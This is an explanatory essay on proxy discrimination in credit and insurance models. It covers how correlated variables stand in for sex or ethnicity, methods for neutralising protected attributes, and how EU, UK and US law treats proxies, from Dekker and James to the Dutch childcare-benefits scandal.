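The hypothetical lender's classifier could disadvantage women without using sex as an input because women had spent fewer months in their current jobs. The column recording those months therefore contained some information about sex. Most datasets have many such columns, and a training algorithm will combine them whenever doing so helps predict the outcome.

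### How weak clues add up

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among members of a group than among everyone else. Suppose 30% of loan applicants from an ethnic minority live in a certain district, compared with 10% of other applicants. Living there then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Having a prepaid phone also has a ratio of 3 (60% against 20%), and using a particular money-transfer service has a ratio of 4 (40% against 10%).

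Each of these clues is weak evidence alone, but together they multiply the odds that an applicant belongs to the minority. Those odds start at 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. For an applicant with all three clues, they rise to 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 9, which is a probability of 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%.

| | Minority applicants | Other applicants | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
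| Live in the district | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| Also have a prepaid phone | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| Also use the transfer service | 144 | 16 | 90% |

Only 144 of the 2,000 minority applicants have all three clues, so the lender can be nearly sure about a few people and has to guess about the rest. Missing clues are informative too, since an applicant with none has only a 6% chance of belonging to the minority. A real credit file may have hundreds of columns.

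The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent within each group. Minority applicants who live in the district must be as likely to have a prepaid phone as other minority applicants, and the same must hold among non-minority applicants. If everyone in the district had a prepaid phone because its shops sold no other kind, the phone would add no information to the address. The odds would then be 0.25 × 3 × 4 = 3 and the probability 75%. Income, address and phone type tend to be related, so multiplying their separate ratios often overstates how strongly a file indicates group membership.

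Variables can reveal a removed attribute in combination even when none of them does so alone. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses an example from a well-known set of German credit records. The records include single women and women borrowing for a car, but no single women borrowing for a car. Being single and wanting a car loan therefore identify an applicant in these records as a man, though neither fact does so alone.

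### What deletion does to the other weights

Nobody instructs a classifier to guess people's groups. It does something equivalent when the group would have helped it predict the outcome, and linear regression shows how. Let the outcome Y depend on a permitted variable X and a protected attribute Z:

Y = a + bX + cZ + error

Here c is the effect of Z when X stays the same. If Z tends to rise with X, its average value at each X might be k + dX, where d is the slope. Replacing Z with that average gives

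Y = (a + ck) + (b + cd)X + error

Without Z, the algorithm therefore gives X a weight of b + cd instead of b. Statisticians call the difference, cd, omitted-variable bias.

A hypothetical car insurer's customers cost it an average of £300 a year, plus £20 for every thousand miles they drive, plus £200 if they are men. Half of its customers drive 6,000 miles a year, and 30% of those are men. The other half drive 14,000 miles, and 70% of those are men. The share of men therefore rises by 40 percentage points over 8,000 miles, or 5 points per thousand miles. If the insurer removes sex from its pricing model and retrains it, the charge per thousand miles becomes £20 + £200 × 0.05 = £30. A third of this new charge stands in for sex, and women who drive a lot pay it too.

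The bias is zero only if c or d is zero. If men drove less than women, d would be negative, and removing Z would make the model underestimate how much mileage adds to cost. With many inputs, the effect of Z spreads over all the inputs that help predict Z, which makes it harder to see. The formula is not exact for logistic regression or more complicated models, but they can also shift the effect of Z onto other inputs.

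### Training with the attribute and then neutralising it

Deleting sex before training causes the problem, so Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose keeping it in the training data. The insurer first trains on both mileage and sex, which gives the correct effects of £20 per thousand miles and £200 for sex. It then sets prices using the same value of Z for everybody. If it uses the average, 0.5, every customer pays £300 + £100, plus £20 per thousand miles.

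The table compares this with the alternatives. The last column shows the average difference between a customer's price and the cost the full formula predicts for that customer.

| Inputs | Price at 6,000 miles | Price at 14,000 miles | Men's average minus women's | Average distance from expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage and sex | Women £420, men £620 | Women £580, men £780 | £264 | £0 |
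| Mileage only, sex deleted | £480 | £720 | £96 | £84 |
| Mileage, with sex set to 0.5 for all | £520 | £680 | £64 | £100 |
| Neither | £600 | £600 | £0 | £132 |

Pope and Sydnor's method leaves a gap of £64 between men and women, which is exactly the cost of the men's extra 3,200 miles. Simple deletion leaves a gap of £96, because mileage also acts as a proxy for sex and adds another £32. The method is less accurate than simple deletion but more accurate than a ban on mileage, and Pope and Sydnor claim this greater accuracy as its advantage over banning contentious variables.

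Some women gain from this method, but the 350 in every 500 who drive 6,000 miles pay £40 more than they would if the insurer had simply deleted sex. A rival that deleted sex could charge those customers £480, leaving the first insurer with drivers who pay £680 but cost £720 on average. An insurer would therefore struggle to use the method unless a regulator required all insurers to use it.

Actuaries have a version of this method for nonlinear models. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022 to predict each customer's cost once as a man and once as a woman, and to average the two in fixed proportions. With equal weights, the result for someone who drives 6,000 miles is again £520, the average of £420 and £620. Simply deleting sex from the model also averages these two figures, but it weights them by the 70:30 mix of women and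 men at that mileage, so the guess about sex enters the price.

Both methods require data on each customer's group during training, which many firms do not have. British car insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, that they do not collect data on race or ethnicity. Without that data, they could not use either method to neutralise ethnicity.

### Competing definitions of a proxy

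People who object to proxies disagree about which variables are proxies. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) finds that some definitions depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, define a proxy most broadly, as any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. Shoe size and mileage both qualify, as do most of the columns in a bank's files. The researchers make this definition more useful by measuring all the features together. They train a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining features and report its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

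*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) traces a much narrower definition to the US Federal Reserve. It requires that a feature predict the outcome only through its association with the group, so b in the regression must be zero. The standard example is shoe size in car insurance, since big feet predict claims only because men tend to have them. The Times' *You want car insurance?* (2011) toyed with the idea of pricing by shoe size shortly before the EU's court banned pricing by sex, and the law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers against it. Under this definition, mileage is not a proxy, even though a third of the insurer's mileage charge comes from mileage's association with sex. The definition seems too narrow, because most useful variables predict the outcome partly through the group and partly on their own.

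A third approach examines how the model uses its inputs. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents a method that searches a program for any internal component that is closely associated with the attribute and affects the decision, then repairs it. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapted the idea to regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. Because a component can combine several inputs, this approach can find a proxy even when no single column looks suspicious. It also ignores a column that reveals the attribute if the model does not use that column.

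Sharma prefers a definition by the legal and computing researchers Weerts, Kelly-Lyth, Binns and Adams-Prassl, who ask how well someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from the feature. A lender can apply this test without knowing which borrowers repaid, so it can check each feature once and use the result for every model. But the definition ignores whether the feature is relevant to the decision. For example, a diagnosis of prostate cancer reveals a person's sex with near certainty, but a life insurer has an obvious reason to ask about it other than to learn the applicant's sex.

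Sonna and Grastien use a stricter, logical definition, in which a variable is a proxy if, in some context, its value lets one deduce the attribute with certainty. They prove that whenever such a proxy exists, one can write two rules that treat every real person identically although only one mentions the attribute. In the German records, all the single people who want a car loan are men, so "approve single men who want a car loan" and "approve single people who want a car loan" select the same applicants. An inspector who only reads the inputs would object to the first rule and pass the second. The weakness is that the deduction depends on a particular dataset, and one woman who is single and wants a car loan would invalidate it.

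The size of cd relative to b is more useful than any of these labels for deciding what to do about a variable. It shows how much of the variable's weight comes from the protected attribute and how much the insurer would lose by dropping it.

### Deliberate masking and learned proxies

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, lists proxies among the ways a system can discriminate unintentionally, and treats deliberate discrimination through AI separately. In deliberate masking, someone looks for a variable that will exclude a group without naming it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA*, gives the examples of a high school as a proxy for race and paternity leave as a proxy for sex.

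A learned proxy arises when a developer wants to predict an outcome such as default or job performance, and the algorithm finds a variable that helps. For example, it may give weight to a high school because the school's past students had different outcomes. The finished model may be identical to one designed by someone who intended to discriminate, so an investigator can seldom infer motive from its weights and has to look at emails, earlier versions of the model, and who added the variable and why. A hand-picked variable is suspicious if it predicts nothing once the protected attribute is in the model, though an algorithm can also select such a variable by itself.

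Removing one proxy may achieve little, whether a person chose it to exclude a group or a model learned it from data. The person will find another variable, and the model, once retrained, will move some of the lost weight to other variables that correlate with the group. Intent matters more for blame and for which legal claim someone can bring.

### Sharma's test and feature adjuster

Lenders already screen for proxies, but often informally. Sharma cites interviews by Emily Black and colleagues in which practitioners described keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables, based partly on judgement and partly on improvised statistics. His November 2026 paper proposes a uniform test and a way to alter the variables that fail it. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so it would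 profit if lenders could keep variables they now have to drop.

The test divides a feature into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of people, finds the share of group members in each, and compares the highest share with a threshold. An average over all the regions can miss a small region where group members are concentrated, which a flexible model would exploit. Sharma simulated 10,000 people, 20% of them in the group, with one feature that had a small region where 91% of people were group members. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02 and its AUC 0.52, so a lender relying on either measure would have accepted the feature.

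The threshold has to allow for the size of the group. If a lender flagged only regions where at least 95% of people belong to the group, a region would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to reveal a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. The lender would hardly ever find a proxy for a small minority. Sharma instead fixes the likelihood ratio B and calculates the threshold T from the group's share of the population, π:

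T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

When B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a group that makes up a fifth, and 37% for a group that makes up 3%.

This is a clear improvement on a fixed cut-off, but the choice of B determines the result, and Sharma leaves that choice to the lender. One suggestion is to look at the ratios of variables that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. That would tie the standard to current practice, which a critic may want to question. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the journal version of Fagan's article, suggests that lawmakers could, over time, develop caps on a variable's proxy power.

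The test also covers only one feature at a time. The district, the prepaid phone and the transfer service have likelihood ratios of 3, 3 and 4, so each would pass easily with B at 19. Together they have a ratio of 36, which exceeds B. Sharma acknowledges this limit and leaves such combinations to tests that compare outcomes between groups.

The feature adjuster is for variables that fail. It uses each person's other features to calculate a correction, which it adds to that person's value for the variable. During training, the adjuster is penalised for making large corrections and for any region where the group is still concentrated. It requires data on people's groups only during training.

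In the simulations, the adjuster cut the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had failed the test then passed. Where the feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that the lender would have lost by removing it. Sharma also tried the method on 2018 census data from California, in a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. People listed in the census as "some other race" made up 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high school diploma. Education therefore failed the test with B at 3, though it would have passed easily at 19. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster reduced the 29% to 16% and avoided about three-quarters of that loss.

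The adjustment hides information about the group in one column but leaves all of it in the dataset. The adjusted value is the original value plus a correction that depends only on the other features, which the lender's model also receives. A flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original. Random noise, which Sharma used as a comparison, cannot be subtracted this way, but on the census data it destroyed nearly all of education's value before it hid the group as well as the adjuster did. Sharma reports the group shares within the feature and the model's accuracy, but neither shows whether the model's decisions about the two groups became more alike. A lender could use the adjuster to pass an inspection of its columns without changing much else.

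### British car insurance after the ban on sex

British insurers had to stop pricing by sex on 21 December 2012, after the *Test-Achats* ruling. Their market offers a large but imperfect test of what removing an attribute achieves. Before the ban, a columnist in The Times could buy car insurance for a 20-year-old daughter for £1,500, while insurance for a son of the same age would have cost £2,300. The difference was mostly confined to young drivers, and according to Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018), men and women of 40 paid the same.

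The insurers' trade association predicted that women under 26 would pay 25% more and men 10% less, according to Marie Claire's *Car insurance for women set to soar*. The first figures after the ban varied. Insurance Post's *Youngest female motorists hit with 50% premium rise, claims report* says that a month after the ban, the comparison site Uswitch reported rises of up to 50% for women aged 17 and 18 and a fall of 5% for men of that age. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* says that the AA, a motoring organisation, found a rise of about 12% for women aged 17 to 22 and hardly any change for men.

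The comparison site GoCompare then looked at 7 million quotes from the year to November 2013. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) reports that women's average premium had fallen by £59 and that only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. The average for all drivers had fallen by £146, so men had presumably gained more than women. Premiums were falling generally that year, so it is hard to say how much of any change came from the ban. But the figures all suggest that young women's premiums rose relative to young men's, as expected when insurers stop using sex.

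The gap between men and women remained. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* gives average quotes from the comparison site Quotezone for the first quarter of 2025, grouped by the title customers chose. The table shows how much higher the average quote was for "Mr" than for each of the women's titles.

| Age | Average for "Mr" | Excess over "Mrs" | Excess over "Miss" | Excess over "Ms" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
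| 30 | £1,127 | £174 | £227 | £313 |
| 40 | £918 | £131 | £224 | £187 |
| 50 | £650 | £90 | −£49 | £130 |
| 60 | £481 | £83 | £77 | £100 |

Men's quotes are higher in every comparison except with 50-year-old women who use the title "Miss". Both comparison sites that supplied data to Which? say the title does not affect the price. They attribute the gap to differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. Confused.com, one of the two sites, says men are twice as likely to have a more severe conviction, such as one for careless driving.

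That explanation fits both a fair price and a proxy effect. In the table of invented premiums, men paid £64 more because they drove further and another £32 because the insurer had used mileage to guess their sex, but the average difference doesn't show how much came from each cause. A claim in the newsletter backofmind that the gap widened after the ban has the same problem. One reader objected that the figures compared averages instead of similar drivers.

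Occupation seems the most likely proxy for sex, since most builders are men and most nurses are women. ITIJ reports that the AA's figures suggested insurers were giving occupation more weight after the ban. According to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the ratings agency Fitch disagreed that this made occupation a proxy for sex, citing a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, mostly men, got lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, mostly women. Owners of mobile discos got the highest quotes, probably because they drive late at night, when more fatal accidents happen.

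The survey is good evidence that occupation matters independently of sex. But it dates from before the ban, when insurers could put sex into the formula directly and didn't need to infer it. In the terms of the regression, the survey is evidence about b, whereas the dispute is about whether the weight on occupation later rose to b + cd. A better test would compare quotes for drivers identical except for their jobs, before and after December 2012. If builders' quotes rose relative to nurses' when insurers removed sex from the formula, with no change in how either group drove, the most likely explanation would be that some of the weight once given to sex had shifted to occupation.

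### Removing, adjusting or keeping a relevant variable

Removing a variable like shoe size makes sense because an insurer can use it only to guess a customer's sex. But if the invented insurer removed mileage too, everyone would pay £600, including the women who drive 6,000 miles and cost it £420. A rule meant to stop indirect pricing by sex would then raise women's average premium from £552 to £600. Some people may still prefer equal averages, but these do not necessarily benefit the group with the lower risk.

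Pope and Sydnor's adjustment handles the mixture more precisely by keeping the £20 that mileage really costs and removing the £10 due to sex. It is the best available option when a firm knows people's groups during training and the recorded outcome is trustworthy. It does not correct a distorted outcome. If supervisors underrate women who take career breaks, a model trained on their ratings will penalise career breaks too heavily, and setting everyone's sex to the same value will leave that penalty in place.

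The argument for keeping a variable unchanged is that it measures something the decision-maker may legitimately consider. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at the Financial Conduct Authority, shows both the appeal of this argument and a gap in it. The researchers analysed 6.1 million car insurance policies. The insurers had no record of customers' ethnicity, so the researchers used postcodes to match each policy to census figures for an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

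Premiums were higher in areas with more residents from ethnic minorities. In Luton, where they are 43% of the population, the difference was almost £300. It shrank to £28, on a premium of £627, once the researchers accounted for insurers' own forecasts of claims costs, along with age, type of policy and whether the area was urban. Insurers' actual claims payments followed much the same pattern as the forecasts. This is good evidence that most of the difference reflects the cost of claims in those areas and not a surcharge. An earlier study by the charity Citizens Advice found a £307 gap among its debt clients, but it had no data on claims and so could not show how much of the gap they explained.

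However, the comparison cannot rule out that postcodes work as proxies. The invented insurer would pass the same check after deleting sex, because its customers pay £480 and £720, exactly the average cost of people with their mileage. Those prices still include a charge for sex. To detect a similar charge for ethnicity, the researchers would need to know whether customers of different ethnic groups with the same car, record and address have different claims costs, and nobody holds those data. They also acknowledge that they did not study why risk differs between areas. A driver in Luton may have a legitimate complaint about paying for her neighbours' accidents even if her ethnicity has no influence on the price.

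A firm can most easily defend keeping a relevant variable when it has measured how much of the variable's weight would remain if the model included the protected attribute. Without that measurement, the firm can show that the variable predicts the outcome, but a variable that only stands in for sex would also predict it.

### When deletion is enough

Deletion sometimes works. The most direct evidence that it has worked would be that nobody can predict the attribute from the remaining inputs. To check, a firm can train a separate model to predict the attribute from all those inputs together, then test it on people whose records it has not seen. An AUC close to 0.5 would be encouraging, but Sharma's simulated pocket had almost that figure, so the firm should also look for small sets of people whose attribute the model predicts with confidence. A short application form might pass, but a file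 with addresses, purchases and browsing history almost certainly would not.

Even if the inputs reveal the attribute, deleting it can be enough when it adds nothing to the prediction, that is, when c is zero. The firm can check this by training one model without the attribute and one with it, neutralising the attribute in the second as Pope and Sydnor suggest, and comparing the two results for each person. The invented insurer's two prices differ by £40 for every customer, so deletion is not enough there. If the differences were too small to change anyone's price or decision, including in small subgroups, the remaining variables would not be standing in for the attribute.

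Neither check detects a biased outcome. Ceccon and colleagues tested the effects of such bias by deliberately damaging training data. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of their favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker. They then measured the results on undamaged data. Leaving people out did less harm than researchers usually assume, but strong proxies combined with biased outcomes could do far more. The American health algorithm had this kind of flaw. It already predicted costs about equally well for both races, so adding race would probably have changed its scores very little. Comparing models with and without race would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. Researchers found the bias only by using a separate measure of patients' health.

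A firm therefore also needs some independent evidence about the outcome, and it has to repeat the checks whenever it retrains the model or adds a data source. It also needs to know the protected attribute for at least a sample of people to tell whether a model ignores sex or ethnicity or has learned to infer it.

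## When the law treats a proxy as the protected ground

Suppose a lender finds that one of its variables stands in for sex. If a court in the EU or the UK regards the variable as sex itself, the discrimination is direct and the lender will almost never have a defence. If the court regards it as something else that affects women more, the discrimination is at most indirect, and the lender can try to justify using the variable.

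Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, imagine a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The company might defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that no other method would keep passengers safe. That argument would not help against a claim of direct discrimination, just as accurate statistics did not justify sex-based insurance prices in *Test-Achats*. An indirect claim also requires proof of a disadvantage to a group, often from figures that only the company has, whereas a single claimant can win a direct claim by showing why the company rejected her. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

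### Pregnancy and pension age

In 1981 Elisabeth Dekker applied to teach at a Dutch training centre for young adults and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre's board turned her down because its insurer would not cover her pay while she was away, and the centre could not afford a replacement as well. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be turned down for being pregnant. The court did not accept the cost as a defence. It also did not matter that no man had applied, or that the board would have hired a woman who was not pregnant.

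In the same year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*. Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a council swimming pool. She got in free and he paid 75p, because the council gave free entry to anyone over the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The council only wanted to help people living on pensions. Three of the five judges held that it had still discriminated directly, since Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

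The council's rule did not mention sex, but it relied on an age limit that differed for men and women. British judges now describe the link in *James* as an "exact correspondence". Weerts and colleagues explain that everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. Men of 50 and 70 paid the same as women of their age. The correspondence was still exact because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man aged 60 to 64.

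### Electricity meters in a Roma district

Few neighbourhoods contain only one ethnic group, so under the British test almost no postcode could count as ethnicity. In 2015 the European Court of Justice provided another way to connect a district with ethnicity in law. The Bulgarian electricity supplier CHEZ had fixed its meters about six metres above the ground in Gizdova mahala, a mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa. Elsewhere the usual height was 1.7 metres, according to Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015). CHEZ said people had tampered with meters and illegally connected to the network. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district but was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter, which was as high as her neighbours'.

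The court held that she could still sue. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most people in the district. The judges left that finding to the Bulgarian court but told it to consider CHEZ's reported statement that Roma were behind most of the tampering, and the fact that the company had treated a whole district as suspects for years.

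If ethnicity had played no part in the decision, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity* interprets the judgment to mean that the stigma was too harmful to justify. It adds that the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before the Bulgarian court ruled, so the court never made a finding about the company's reasons.

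In *CHEZ*, whether the discrimination was direct depended on the company's reason for choosing the district. The overlap between district and ethnicity was only evidence of that reason.

### Country of birth in Denmark

Two years later the court was much less helpful to Ismar Huskic. He was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his Danish-born partner applied to Jyske Finans for a car loan and sent copies of their driving licences. The lender asked him, but not her, for a passport or residence permit, because its internal rules required this of anyone whose licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. Denmark's equality board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination, and a district court thought the discrimination was direct.

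In *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both views. Ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as shared nationality, religion, language and traditions. Country of birth is at most one more factor, so it has no "direct or inextricable link" to ethnic origin. This part of the ruling is reasonable, because the lender would have sent the same request to a Nairobi-born child of two Danish diplomats.

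The court's reasoning on indirect discrimination is harder to accept. Mr Huskic's side argued that the rule favoured people of Danish ethnicity, whatever his own ethnic origin was. The court answered that a measure must disadvantage people of a particular ethnic origin, whereas this one applied to everybody born outside the region. A lender that burdened only people born in Bosnia might therefore face more legal risk than one that burdened people born in Bosnia, Ghana and Pakistan alike. Developers often merge small categories into one such as "born abroad", so the same reasoning could be used to defend a model that harms many minorities at once.

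| Case | Criterion | Did everyone disadvantaged share the characteristic? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Pregnancy | Yes, all were women | Direct |
| *James* (1990) | State pension age | Yes, all were men | Direct |
| *CHEZ* (2015) | Living in a mostly Roma district | No | Direct if the residents' ethnicity was a reason |
| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Birth outside the EU and EFTA | No | Neither |
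| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing large signs of belief at work | No | Direct discrimination by religion is likely |

### How close the link has to be

The last row of the table shows that EU judges do not require a proxy to overlap exactly with the protected ground. In *WABE*, the European Court of Justice held that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs is not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a belief. A ban on only large and conspicuous signs probably is direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also apply to a worker wearing a large political party badge.

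Weerts and colleagues suggest that the direct discrimination cases share a deterministic link between the proxy and the protected ground, rather than a statistical one. Ms Dekker could say that she would not have been pregnant but for her sex, and a Muslim worker could say that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. Mr Huskic could not say that he would have been born elsewhere but for his ethnicity. Weerts and colleagues admit that no court has stated the rule this way. The rule is also open to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that nobody can change a person's race or sex and keep everything else about the person the same.

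Taken literally, the "but for" test would also cover too much. In a British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship broke down. She argued that none of it would have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal found that the manager dismissed her because of the break-up and that her sex was only part of the background. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the criterion must have had a significant influence on the decision, though it need not have been the main cause.

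Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue instead that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker counts the person's protected characteristic as a reason to treat them worse. This test fits *CHEZ* well if the company picked the district because Roma lived there. But Eastleigh's council did not think that being a man was a reason to charge Mr James, so under this test he probably had only an indirect claim. A trained model does not count anything as a reason in the way a person does, so this test would make discrimination by a learned proxy indirect unless a person behind the model counted the characteristic that way.

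### When a learned proxy is direct discrimination

Most writers have assumed that biased algorithms discriminate indirectly. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) calls a narrow focus on indirect discrimination legally flawed and argues that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. Its best support is that neither *Dekker* nor *James* depended on anyone's hostility. If a well-meaning council can discriminate directly by using pension age as a criterion, it is hard to see why an employer should escape liability because software selected the criterion.

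Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, trained on ten years of mostly male CVs, had learned to mark down graduates of two all-women's colleges. If only women had attended those colleges, the case is close to *James*, because everyone who received this penalty was a woman, even though most women had studied elsewhere and avoided it. The tool also marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". That word corresponds less closely to sex, since a man may have coached a women's football team. A British judge who insisted on exact correspondence might call this second penalty indirect discrimination, while an EU judge who followed *WABE* could call it direct.

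Weerts and colleagues turn these cases into a two-part framework. A claimant first shows *proxy capacity*, meaning that a variable or combination of variables is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. The claimant then shows *proxy use*, meaning that the model relied on that link and the claimant was worse off. Both parts matter. Software could probably work out skin colour from the photos in a face-recognition dataset, for example, but this does not show that a given model uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

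They test the first part on a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. The category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. They think these categories almost certainly have an inextricable link to sex, because the words themselves refer to it. The four exceptions may well be clerical errors. Courts would have to overlook such cases, because otherwise a single clerical error could turn direct discrimination into indirect discrimination.

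The same file lists 23 people born in Laos, all of them in the category "Asian or Pacific Islander". The overlap is perfect, but the authors expect a claim to fail because 23 people are too few to establish a rule and because of *Jyske Finans*. Anyone who searches a model for exact overlap can find it by chance in small groups. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers are women and an auditor looks at 1,000 unrelated clusters of five borrowers each. About 31 of the clusters will contain only women by chance. A court therefore needs some explanation of the link as well as the count.

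Sometimes no single column is a proxy, but a combination of columns is. If a school admitted only boys until 1990, having attended it reveals little about a younger applicant's sex, but an applicant over 55 who attended it is a man. Weerts and colleagues call this a complex proxy. They see no reason in principle why it should not count as the protected ground, but they cannot say how complicated a combination judges will accept. To show that a model used the combination, the claimant would change the relevant entries and see whether her score changes, which is easy with two columns but very hard with the pixels of a photo.

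### Why most learned proxies are probably indirect

Proxies that nearly match a protected group will be far more common than proxies that match it exactly. In the earlier example of a district, a prepaid phone and a money-transfer service, 144 of the 160 applicants with all three belonged to an ethnic minority. If a lender refused all 160, the British test would give none of them a claim of direct discrimination, because 16 of them do not belong to the minority. It seems odd that the other 144 should lose an absolute protection because the model wrongly grouped 16 people with them. But any cut-off below 100%, such as 90% or 95%, would be arbitrary, and no court has adopted one.

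There is also a good reason not to set the threshold much lower. When women and men differ in how often they default, any accurate model will reproduce part of that difference through its other inputs. If statistical association were enough for direct discrimination, a lender could not use income or time in the job, however strong its reasons, and indirect discrimination would have few cases left to cover. Weerts and colleagues accept this, offering their framework for the clearest cases and warning developers not to treat passing it as proof that a model is lawful.

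How much claimants lose by this depends on how easily companies can justify indirect discrimination. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in 2018 that they often can, because predicting well is itself a legitimate aim and no human alternative is likely to predict as well. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, disputes this. She imagines a hiring model that favours people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. People who score highly do get promoted, but the managers who promote them may prefer men. In that case the model accurately predicts the managers' bias, and she thinks judges could refuse to accept its accuracy as a justification, or could require the employer to explain why slow speech matters for the job.

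Her argument is sound, but she concedes that existing case law may not extend that far. She makes a stronger case that an employer should switch to a less biased system if it can reasonably get one that is equally accurate. Fewer claimants would need to prove direct discrimination if courts enforced that duty strictly, but if courts accept accuracy as a sufficient justification, most cases will depend on the boundary drawn in *James* and *CHEZ*.

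### The Dutch childcare-benefits system

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In the wider scandal, the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often made them repay years of benefits. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these families, and the government resigned the next month.

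In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's model had not needed applicants' nationality and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had also used nationality to search for organised fraud. In one case, after a suspicion about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials looked up about 6,000 applicants with that nationality. The authority fined the office €2.75 million in 2021. In the same year, Amnesty International concluded in *Xenophobic Machines* that the office had engaged in racial profiling, because it had treated foreign nationality as a sign of likely fraud. Amnesty also found that the officials who checked high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score.

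Although the model openly used nationality as an input, a parent who relied on the EU's Racial Equality Directive or Dutch equal-treatment law still had to connect nationality with ethnic origin. The directive covers social benefits but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. Dutch equal-treatment law likewise protects people against discrimination in social benefits based on race, but not on nationality.

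The indicator did not overlap exactly with ethnic origin, since it also picked out German and American parents and missed Dutch citizens of Turkish or Moroccan descent. An inextricable link is hard to argue after *Jyske Finans*, because nationality, like country of birth, is only one element of ethnic origin. *CHEZ* is more promising, because a judge could ask why officials thought nationality was relevant to fraud. The Ghanaian search suggests that they extended suspicion from a few people to everyone with the same background. But that search was not part of the model, so it is only indirect evidence of why the model had the indicator.

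The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears discrimination complaints, looked at the effects of the tax office's selection and found in a preliminary study in 2022 that the office had selected parents with a foreign background for checks more often than others. This was enough for a presumption of discrimination, which the office then had to rebut in individual cases. The finding does not show how much of the gap came from the nationality indicator. Many of the best-known victims came to the office's attention through a fraud team's investigations of childminding agencies, and other inputs may also have correlated with origin.

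### Intent in American credit law

The US Supreme Court has similarly separated citizenship from national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), it held that an employer who refused to hire non-citizens had not discriminated by national origin. More than 96% of the workers at the plant were of Mexican ancestry, so the rule did not serve to keep out people of that ancestry. But the Court added that a citizenship rule would be unlawful if it had the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

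Under the 2026 ECOA rule, liability for credit discrimination depends on purpose and no longer on effect. A neutral criterion is now unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on that characteristic. A close overlap between the criterion and the characteristic may help prove that intention, but the intention must still be shown.

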